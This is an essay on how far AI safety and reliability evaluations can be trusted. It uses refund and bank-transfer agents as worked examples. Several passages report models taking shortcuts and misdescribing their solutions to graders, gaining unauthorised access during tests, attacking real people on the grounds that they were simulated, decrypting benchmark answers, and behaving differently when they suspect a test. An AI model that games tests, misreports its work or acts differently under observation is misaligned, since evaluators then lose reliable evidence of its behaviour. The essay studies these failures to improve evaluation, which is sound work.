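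The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because in a similar Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty had changed the measure but not the behaviour. A developer who validated the measure before this training and kept using it afterwards would have missed the change.

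A model's own account of its work can mislead graders in a similar way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating. This at first looked like a bug in the grader because the model's descriptions of those solutions sounded honest, but the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had described.

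In both cases the remedy was a small validation study that compared the measure with something closer to the behaviour itself, here the solutions. For the refund agent, people could examine a few hundred complete cases, including the refusals, and see whether their verdicts match the automatic score. Caban suggests that graders should reach a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.80 before their scores are used to decide whether a product is released. But agreement isn't enough, because two graders who look only for wrong payments will agree perfectly about the agent that declines everyone, and both will miss its wrongful refusals.

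Caban also proposes a formula for how successive faults in a test reduce its valid signal. If 70% of the signal survives the choice of tasks, 80% survives the simulation of users and 75% survives the grading, at most 42% is left. Caban calls this a heuristic, which is about right, because errors in different stages can cancel as well as multiply, and Caban could not estimate the grading term for any of the benchmarks examined. The formula is a useful reminder that losses can accumulate across stages, but a reader can't use the 42% to correct a failure rate.

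Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report such tests. In it, Anthropic explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on tests that someone built, and that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, including for requests where the user means no harm. By that standard, the refund report is incomplete even as a count of errors. It should also give the size of the payments at stake and the number of honest customers the agent turned away.

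A measurement can be sound and still not support the claim based on it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology, where some tests require a model to find errors that the testers added to published laboratory protocols. A high score shows that the model can find planted errors, but it isn't direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment had failed, which is the ability that worries people who study biological weapons. The two abilities may overlap, but measuring how much would take another test.

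### Different tasks, users, safeguards and versions

Even a valid measurement applies first to the test conditions. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments on how AI affects people's performance, treats a single study as evidence about one configuration. It asks researchers to state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems their result covers, and what further evidence would extend it. The same rule makes sense for agent tests that involve no human participants.

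A change of task can greatly affect how two models compare. Suppose two models tie on a broad index of benchmarks, and an employer then tries both on its own research work and grades the results by hand. One model might do much worse than the other, perhaps because it stops at its first attempt or misses the key findings. A benchmark with one correct answer per question could easily fail to reveal such faults.

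Two systems can therefore tie on a broad index and still differ greatly on a particular job. The employer's own result wouldn't necessarily generalise either, since it would come from one organisation's tasks and graders, and another employer might find a smaller gap or one that favours the other system.

Test results also depend on who the users are. Many tests of customer service agents, including the one that supplied the airline tasks, use a language model to play the customer. Caban reviews a study that replaced the simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated customers were more polite than the real ones and asked more questions. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The choice of simulator alone changed success rates by up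 to nine percentage points. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. A retailer whose customers differ from the simulated ones might get a different error rate from the same agent.

Safeguards can also make the tested system differ from the one in use. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for these Anthropic models, points out that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has added classifiers (programs that detect and block certain content). A test of one is good evidence about the other only where the classifiers make no difference. For dangerous abilities, testing without safeguards is the cautious choice, because it shows what could happen if they failed. But such a test could overstate how well the system serves ordinary customers, since a classifier might also block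 some honest ones.

Testers can even be wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The test environment, which belonged to an outside company, was supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the internet.

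New versions raise the same question every few weeks. In one test by peralice, Fable 5.1 took a tempting shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The earlier result would have been a poor guide to the newer model, overstating how often it took the shortcut. Changes to the scaffold can also make earlier results unreliable, so Pan and colleagues want new tests of whatever a change affects.

Research on loss of control shows the extent of this problem most clearly. The worry in this field is that an AI system might act against its developers' intentions in ways they can't correct. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. Three team members rated each study for construct validity, coverage and external validity, and settled differences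 by majority vote. No study received a high rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because nobody could responsibly test an AI's ability to escape and copy itself under fully realistic conditions.

For less dangerous systems, the best reply is to collect evidence where the system will work. Before letting the agent pay anyone, the retailer could have it process live requests in the background while employees make the real decisions, then compare its decisions with theirs. Once the agent is in use, the retailer could monitor its payments. The agent would handle about 60,000 refunds in a month. If the retailer checked them all and found no wrong payment, the bound would fall to 0.005%, or one wrong payment every ten days, and it would apply to real customers and current software. If the checks caught only half of all wrong payments, the bound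 would double.

Monitoring also has limits. It finds errors after the money has gone, and its data come from last month's customers. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reports but warn that people might not detect the most severe incidents or be able to recover from them. Monitoring therefore suits a retailer, which can recover from a few mistaken refunds and learn from them, better than it suits a safety case about mass casualties.

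### When a model recognises the test

Every method so far relies on the system not reacting to being measured. That is reasonable for a pump or a reactor's fuel, but current AI models often notice that they are being tested, and some act differently when they do. This is usually called evaluation awareness.

The review by Uuk and colleagues covered models up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in. Newer models have made that finding out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases in its test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts on goals its developers don't intend).

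Anthropic's own figure for the model is narrower, counting only transcripts in which a judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The company's auditors put the model through many scenarios, and an investigator with tools for reading its internal states then reviewed each transcript. The judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a connection. The model reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card.

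The objection in that post is that the system card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either the direction or the size. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *a* be the share of tests in which a model is aware. Then

observed rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of tests and is aware that it is being tested in 43% of them. If it never misbehaves when aware, its rate when unaware is 5.3%. If awareness makes no difference, the rate is 3%. If it misbehaves only when aware, perhaps because it thinks nothing real is at stake, the rate when unaware is zero. If the model were instead aware in 96% of tests, with the same 3% overall, its rate when unaware could be anywhere from zero to 75%. The extremes are unlikely, but knowing how often the model is aware isn't enough to rule them out.

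Suppose the refund agent had been aware that it was being tested in 96% of its tests, and a cautious retailer ignored all of those. That would leave 40 clean tests, which exclude only error rates above 7%, or 144 wrong payments a day. This illustrates the worst case, since routine refund requests may look far less like a test than the scenarios in an alignment audit.

Studies of the effect have found it in both directions. In the test by peralice, one extra line told the model that its environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. If this holds up, tests that are easy to recognise make Fable 5.2 look much safer than it is. The result comes from a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

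OpenAI has found a gap in the other direction, with models doing worse in tests than in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as what an agent does when it meets a warning or a restriction partway through a long task, and found this gap in all six models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

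These results may be compatible. The line added for Fable 5.2 stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed part of the objective as well as that this was a test. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have run both on the same model.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise its score on tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models must find obscure facts on the web. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find obscure facts.

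Developers can measure the effect with an experiment that runs the same tasks with and without cues that reveal a test, assigns the cues at random, and reports the difference with its margin of error. Comparing aware and unaware runs from an existing audit gives weaker evidence, because a model is more likely to notice the clumsier scenarios, and those may differ in other ways. The experiment will underestimate the effect if the model already suspects a test in most runs, since an extra cue then changes little. Developers therefore also need scenarios that the model can't tell from real work, or a comparison with real work like the one Hsu and Arnesen made. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real work directly. Such a comparison is only as good as the match between the test cases and the production cases, so external validity is still a question here, though a smaller one.

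Until developers report such effects, readers have to decide what to do with results from models that knew or suspected they were in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue against disregarding bad behaviour when the model believed that nobody could get hurt. Their investigation followed a security incident in the AI Security Institute's own tests, in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people unconnected with its task, through software they depended on. In simulated repeats of the incident, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

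Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, at least until someone has measured how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

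## From a claim about the system to a justified use

Suppose the retailer has settled all these doubts and knows that the agent makes a wrong payment in at most 0.3% of real requests, the upper limit from 1,000 error-free tests. To decide whether to let the agent pay unattended, the retailer still has to know what a wrong payment costs, whether it can get the money back, what it costs to check a payment and how much it gains by using the agent. Someone with the authority to do so also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

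Developers often leave these matters out when they publish evaluations. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), they typically score a model's responses to a set of hostile prompts, compare the scores with earlier versions or a threshold, and present the result as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. The paper compares this practice to early drug approvals, which treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide led to stricter trials. Larger trials improve the estimate of how often harm occurs, but someone still has to weigh that harm against the benefit.

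*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) separates how well evidence supports an inference from what happens if an institution relies on that inference. In its example, an employer's model accurately predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The model's accuracy supports the forecast, but it doesn't show that the applicant lacks diligence or that the rejection is justified.

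### A rule for when to check

Suppose an employee can check each payment before it goes out, and the check costs *c* and catches every error. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate and *L* the loss from one error. A checked payment costs *c*, and an unchecked one costs *pL* on average. Unchecked use is therefore better only when

*pL* < *c*

A wrong refund costs the retailer £40 and a check costs £1. A wrong transfer costs £20,000 and a check costs £5. The table applies the 0.3% limit to transfers too, which is a generous assumption for the bank.

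| | Refunds | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one error (*L*) | £40 | £20,000 |
| Cost of one check (*c*) | £1 | £5 |
| Average loss per unchecked payment at *p* = 0.3% | £0.12 | £60 |
| Failure rate at which checking breaks even (*c*/*L*) | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Clean tests needed to exclude a higher rate | About 120 | About 12,000 |
| Result after 1,000 clean tests | Unchecked use passes | Unchecked use fails |

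The retailer would spend £2,000 a day on checks to prevent losses of at most £240. It already has eight times as many clean tests as it needs, while the bank has a twelfth of the number it needs.

The bank hasn't shown that unchecked transfers are justified, but they wouldn't necessarily lose money, because the agent's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. When evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action is justified throughout the range. Unchecked refunds are justified throughout it because even 0.3% is far below 2.5%. Unchecked transfers are justified only at the bottom of the range, and the bank can't yet tell whether the agent's rate is that low.

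The bank could get the missing evidence by using the agent and having employees approve each transfer. If they approve 12,000 transfers, at a cost of £60,000, and find no error, the bank has its 12,000 clean tests on real transfers. These checks cost £5 per transfer, so if the agent saves less than that before counting the checks, compared with an employee doing the whole job, the bank is better off without it.

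*L* is the loss that remains after any recovery. If the retailer recovers three-quarters of the money it pays out by mistake, *L* falls to £10 and the break-even failure rate rises to 10%. The bank would have to recover almost 92% of its misdirected money for unchecked transfers to pass at the 0.3% limit.

Some losses cannot be recovered. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of secret information, which cannot be made secret again once disclosed. In a longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they recommend planning for recovery where some failures are acceptable, particularly with new technology that people are still learning to use. They do not think such planning can be the main protection where harm is irreversible or would gravely damage society. In those cases it can help only indirectly, for example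 by detecting near misses early enough for someone to intervene.

A retailer might also let the agent decide when to look for problems. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined whether four frontier models looked for evidence of a risk before they acted. Their decisions about whether to look depended mostly on how severe the harm would be and how burdensome it was to look, and less on how probable the risk was. The models that looked most often weren't always the most likely to stop when they found something. Under the rule, halving the failure rate matters as much as halving the loss, so an agent that gives less weight to probability might check too much where errors are costly but very rare, and too little where small errors are common.

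### Where the rule breaks down

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share *q* of all errors, it saves *qpL*, and unchecked use is better when *qpL* < *c*. With *q* at 80%, the check saves the bank £48 per transfer, well above its £5 cost. But £12 of expected loss per transfer remains, so using the agent with the check costs £17. If *q* were only 5%, the check would save £3, and under the rule the bank should drop it. It would be more sensible not to use the agent for transfers at all, but the rule leaves out that option because it compares only checked and unchecked use.

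The share of errors caught may also fall as the agent improves, since an employee who sees more than 300 correct payments for every wrong one may stop looking closely. A second AI system wouldn't get bored, but it might miss the same things as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a separately developed component makes a system more reliable, though it is very hard to say by how much.

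Failures can also come all at once. Suppose the agent makes no errors on most days, but on one day in 333 a faulty update makes every refund go wrong. The average failure rate is still 0.3% and the rule still favours unchecked use, but the retailer loses £80,000 in a day. A thousand tests on an ordinary day would not reveal this risk, but an employee who checked the first ten refunds each morning would notice the fault immediately, at a cost of £10 a day instead of £2,000. The rule leaves out this option because it only compares checking every refund with checking none.

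Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so the average loss depends mainly on events that almost never appear in tests. Suppose one wrong refund in 1,000 also exposes the retailer's customer records, at a cost of £2 million. The average loss from an error rises from £40 to about £2,040, *pL* rises to £6.12, and unchecked refunds are no longer justified. At the 0.3% error limit, such an exposure would happen about twice a year, yet 1,000 tests would almost certainly not include one.

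An average in pounds can mislead even when it is correct. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discusses a bet at even odds that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to be thick enough as not should take the bet for $1, but a person of moderate means should refuse it for $1,000, because losing that much would hurt more than winning it would help. A bank might easily absorb a loss of £20,000, while for a customer the same loss might be the deposit on a house. The rule can allow for this if *L* measures how bad the loss is for whoever suffers it, but people may disagree about that number, and many would refuse to give one for deaths.

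The party that applies the rule may also not be the one that bears the loss. Suppose the bank reimburses only the first £1,000 of each misdirected transfer. Its expected loss is then £3, which is less than the £5 cost of a check, so it saves money by leaving the agent unchecked. Its customers bear the other £57. Counting everyone's losses would correct the calculation, but it wouldn't settle whether the bank may expose its customers to the risk.

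### Who decides what risk is acceptable

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard in which a safety case aims to show that a system is "acceptably safe" for a given use in a given setting. Engineers can describe the use and the setting, but Bloomfield and Rushby treat what counts as "acceptably" safe as a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

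Bloomfield and Rushby point out that societies don't apply one standard to all deaths. People seem to tolerate deaths caused by cars more than those caused by trains or aircraft, and one judgement put the tolerable risk from self-driving cars at a hundredth of that from human drivers. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led to a published account of how the safety regulator decides which risks are tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby see no equivalent account for AI, where someone would have to compare harms as different as mild distress among millions of chatbot users and injuries at an AI-controlled chemical plant. They also warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale.

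Who may set the standard therefore depends on who stands to lose. The retailer mostly risks its own money, so it can reasonably choose its own limit. The bank risks its customers' savings, so it has a much weaker claim to decide alone. Habli and colleagues say a safety case should explain how the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, came to accept the trade-offs.

It also matters when a developer sets its threshold, because one that did so after seeing the results could always choose a threshold it had met. In the risk management process that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from international standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria. The paper also leaves out responses that merely accept a risk or transfer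 it to someone else, because these don't reduce the harm. The bank's £1,000 limit on reimbursement would be such a transfer.

### Whether safety can be a property of a model

If a justified use depends on costs, checks and the people affected, then perhaps no test of a model can show that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for something close to this in *AI safety is not a model property*. They contend that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety has no clear meaning until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

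Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that the primary defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email filters. An email that asks someone to open a link before a deadline may be ordinary office work or phishing (an attempt to trick the reader into giving access or information). The difference is where the link leads, which the model is never given. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model can burden the rest of society, which again raises the problem of losses borne by others.

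Older engineering practice supports the general point. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because the hazards are in the environment where the software operates. They compare the general quality of software to the quality of the metal in a part, which matters but doesn't make an aircraft safe. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, similarly argues that a model test gives meaningful information about a risk only if it accounts for factors such as who has access to the model and which platform it is part of.

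Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. They don't consider it useless to test or train models for safety, and they accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

An early version of the essay also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent. A reader objected that a model can't know whether the subject consented, and Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example. They added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. This trade-off between the harm prevented and the loss to honest users is much like the comparison of *pL* with *c*. A block inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, provided that the block prevents serious harm and honest users lose little.

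The same reasoning applies to abilities that are dangerous in almost any use. For example, a model might be able to guide an untrained person through every step of making a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this worry was exaggerated, because the information was already online and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That is a claim about particular models and obstacles, and new tests could overturn it. If a model did get novices past those obstacles, releasing it to the public without safeguards would be unjustified under almost any standard of acceptable risk, whatever else people used it for. Context would still matter, since a few uses might remain justified, such as a small group of vetted scientists running the model on an isolated computer.

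Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability also applies widely. If the model can't help make such a pathogen even with good tools and no safeguards, no present use of it can cause harm in that way. Developers can therefore reasonably write safety cases about dangerous abilities without naming a particular use, an approach that Habli and colleagues call "upstream". But this evidence is of little use to the bank, because a model too weak to help make a weapon can still send someone's savings to the wrong account.

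Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Cullen is right about where to put safety measures, and this is compatible with the narrower point that a developer can't tell from the model alone whether a use is safe. Similarly, a car maker can improve the brakes without knowing whether a particular journey is safe.

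### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a claim

So far the developer has supplied *p*, while the retailer and the bank have supplied *L* and *c*. This division of labour assumes that the developer can measure a failure rate without considering what failures cost. Philosophers of science have disputed that assumption since the 1950s.

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that, because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists, not only when they choose topics or advise governments.

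Jeffrey agrees that this follows if scientists accept hypotheses, so he denies that they should. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to vaccinate a monkey but too low for a doctor to vaccinate a child. If the scientist only accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the vet or the doctor gets the wrong advice. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for those with less at stake. Jeffrey wants the scientist to report the probability and let the doctor and the vet make their own decisions.

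The retailer and the bank are in the same position as the vet and the doctor. Suppose the developer called the agent "safe for unattended payments" if its failure rate was below 2.5%, the retailer's break-even point. A bank that trusted the label could lose up to £500 per transfer. If the developer used the bank's limit of 0.025% instead, the retailer would keep paying for checks that cost more than they save. If the developer reported no failures in 1,000 tests, along with the 0.3% upper limit on the failure rate, both could do their own calculations.

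Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, and so must still decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that physics textbooks state laws without assigning probabilities to them.

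The refund agent shows that Rudner's answer matters in practice. If the 1,000 tests were variations on 50 basic requests, the limit could be 5.8% instead of 0.3%. The average loss per unchecked refund would then be up to £2.32, and the retailer should check every payment. A developer who reports 0.3% without comment has decided that the tests are independent enough, and the retailer's decision depends on that judgement.

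Rudner also discusses the choice of a confidence level. The bank needs 12,000 tests at the usual 95% level, and would need about 18,400 at 99%. The stricter level makes the bank more likely to reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.01% would be good enough for the bank, because the average loss would be £2 per transfer. Yet it has only a 30% chance of completing 12,000 tests without a failure, and a 16% chance of completing 18,400. A statistician can calculate these chances, but choosing a level also requires deciding how much worse it is to approve a bad agent than to reject a good one.

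Even using an upper limit for *p* is a cautious choice. If the bank considered every failure rate equally likely before testing, its average estimate after 1,000 clean tests would be about 0.1%, and it would need only about 4,000 to lower that to 0.025%. At the other extreme, someone who always prepared for the worst possibility would assume that the agent fails every time and would never leave it unchecked. Jeffrey thought this far too cautious as a general policy. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

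### Douglas, Betz and the choices behind a number

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas extends Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas shows that scientists also run this risk when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. The main examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

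An influential study published in 1978 exposed rats to dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven experts disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Regulation may be too weak to protect public health if doubtful cases are called harmless, and may impose needless costs on industry if they are called cancerous. Hiding the dose from the pathologists couldn't fully solve the problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

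Scientists also had to choose between a model with a safe threshold and one in which any dose carries some risk. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. The data couldn't show which model was right, because a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect one extra cancer per 100 rats.

Douglas replies to Jeffrey that officials never see most of these decisions, so they can't apply their own values to them. But Douglas gives values only an indirect role. The consequences of an error can affect how much evidence a scientist should demand, but wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it. Scientists don't need to consider these consequences when errors are extremely unlikely or have no effect outside the research.

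People who grade AI tests make similar decisions. Suppose the agent completes 12,000 test transfers, and in one of them it pays the right person a day late. If the grader counts this as a success, the limit is 0.025% and the bank can just about justify unchecked use. If the grader counts it as a failure, the limit rises to about 0.04%, the expected loss rises to nearly £8, and the bank should keep its £5 check. The bank's decision would depend on how the grader classified one payment, and the bank couldn't tell this from the published failure rate.

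In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the ideal of value-free science against arguments of this kind. He proposed that scientists weaken their claims until the evidence supports them beyond reasonable doubt. They can give ranges, say what remains possible, or make a result conditional on an assumption. His example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which advises its authors to match the precision of their statements to the state of knowledge. For the refund agent, this would mean reporting a limit of 0.3% if all 1,000 tests are independent and 5.8% if only the 50 basic requests are. The retailer would then know that its decision depended on which tests are independent and could ask about it.

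*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel still has to translate its claims and the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work. Conditional reports also quickly become unwieldy. With five doubtful choices and two options for each, a complete report would need 32 failure rates. Somebody has to decide which ones readers see, and the harm an omission could cause is relevant to that decision.

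Even so, the influence of the developer's values is a matter of degree. Parker raises objections to the claim that social values unavoidably shape the probabilities climate models produce, and concludes that the objections don't refute the claim entirely but show that it exaggerates the influence. Rudner seems to be right that no report is completely free of value judgements. But a developer who publishes the counts and the main assumptions leaves far more of the decision to the bank than one who publishes only the word "safe". Rudner wanted scientists to state their value judgements precisely, since ignoring them leaves part of the method out of control. In practice this is close to what Betz recommends.

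### Severity weights and pass marks

Some AI metrics already include a judgement about how bad failures are. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use is in effect 1 − *pL*, where *L* is measured in severity weights (0.25 for the mildest violations, 1 for the worst) instead of pounds.

Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 5% of its runs and another commits the worst kind in 1%. The first scores 0.9875 and the second 0.99, so the second looks slightly safer. But if a minor violation costs £40 and the worst kind costs £20,000, the first agent loses £2 per run on average and the second loses £200. Rabanser and colleagues accept that different uses may call for different weightings in their overall reliability score, and advise users to look at the individual metrics. The same advice applies to severity weights. Mukundan and colleagues point out more generally that the choice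 of weights defines what a combined index represents, so a good statistical fit can't show that the weights are right.

Setting a pass mark involves a similar judgement, and the cautious choice depends on the kind of test. It is cautious to count doubtful cases as failures when testing reliability, but as successes when testing whether a model can help make a weapon, because overlooking that ability is the worse mistake. A developer that applied the same grading rule to both tests would be lax in one of them.

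Caution also has drawbacks, and they fall on different people than its benefits do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a simple model to estimate how much an AI system would help people who want to cause harm, and warns that the model's inputs are highly uncertain. Choosing pessimistic inputs risks "crying wolf" and placing needless burdens on AI companies, while choosing optimistic ones would shift the risk to the public. Douglas described the same conflict between industry and public health in the dioxin studies. A company that sets its own pass mark is choosing between its own costs and other people's safety, so the public has good reason to want a say in setting it.

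## What the person relying on a system knows and can check

A bookshop and a toy shop install the same refund agent. They get similar requests and face the same costs as the retailer, so for both, letting the agent pay refunds unchecked makes sense only if it makes wrong payments on fewer than 2.5% of requests. Even so, the bookshop might be justified in letting the agent pay unchecked while the toy shop is not.

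One reason is that they may have different evidence. Suppose the bookshop ran the agent on 120 of its own past requests and found no wrong payment, while the toy shop's owner watched it handle ten requests in a demonstration. An agent that got 5% of requests wrong, twice the acceptable rate, would handle all 120 of the bookshop's requests without an error about 0.2% of the time, but all ten of the toy shop's about 60% of the time. The toy shop's owner would therefore probably have bought the agent even if it were that bad.

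Skill also matters. Both shops can read the developer's report of 1,000 clean tests, but perhaps only the bookshop has an employee who notices that the tests are variations on 50 basic requests and are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem.

The shops may also differ in what they can check and what alternatives they have to the agent. The bookshop gets a full record of every case and can review a sample each week, but the toy shop gets only a monthly total. If something looks wrong, the bookshop's staff can take over refunds the next day. The toy shop no longer employs anyone who knows how to handle them, so it might have to keep using the agent even after finding evidence against relying on it.

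### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, try to distinguish good trust from bad. They hold that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep some contract, a written or unwritten commitment about its behaviour. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

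Someone who sees no risk therefore doesn't trust the system in this sense. This sense is stricter than that of Avižienis and colleagues, in which a retailer that switches on the agent trusts it even if the retailer hasn't considered possible errors.

Jacovi and colleagues want the contract to be explicit because a system can satisfy one contract and violate another. The refund agent might pay the right people every time and still reveal customers' addresses. Even "the model is correct" is a vague contract. Their example is a model that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than a coin flip. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on one half of the cases and 10% on the other. A user who knows which half is which can follow its answers in the first half, reverse them in the second, and be right 90% of the time. The same model is useless to a user who doesn't know this.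 They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether someone could, at least in theory, change the person's trust by changing how well the system keeps the contract. A user who trusts a model because of its polished interface fails this test, because they would trust it just as much if the developer made the model worse and left the interface alone. Their trust is unwarranted even though they may well be right about the model, since products with large budgets often have both good interfaces and good models.

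### Luck and expert advice

A user who trusts a system because they like its interface is right only by luck if the system works well. Jacovi and colleagues accept that trust can be unwarranted even if nothing ever goes wrong, which seems correct. A retailer that chose an agent for its logo does not gain a better reason for that choice if the agent turns out to be good.

The toy shop's owner is a harder case. An agent that failed half the time would almost certainly have made an error in the demonstration, and the owner wouldn't have bought it. Making the agent that much worse would have changed the owner's trust, so the trust is strictly warranted under the definition. But the owner needed to tell an agent with a 1% error rate from one with a 5% error rate, and ten requests are too few for that. For a practical decision, the test should be whether the person's trust would have changed if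 the system had been slightly too unreliable for the purpose.

If the developer updates the agent and nobody repeats the bookshop's 120 tests, the bookshop's trust is based on how last month's agent performed. It no longer depends on how well the current agent works, even if the update was an improvement.

Now suppose the toy shop's owner had hired a consultant, who evaluated the agent properly and recommended it. The owner understands none of the evaluation. If the agent had been worse, the consultant would have found errors and advised against it, and the owner would have listened. The owner's trust therefore passes the test, although the owner has checked nothing. Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's opinion as a legitimate source of trust for non-experts.

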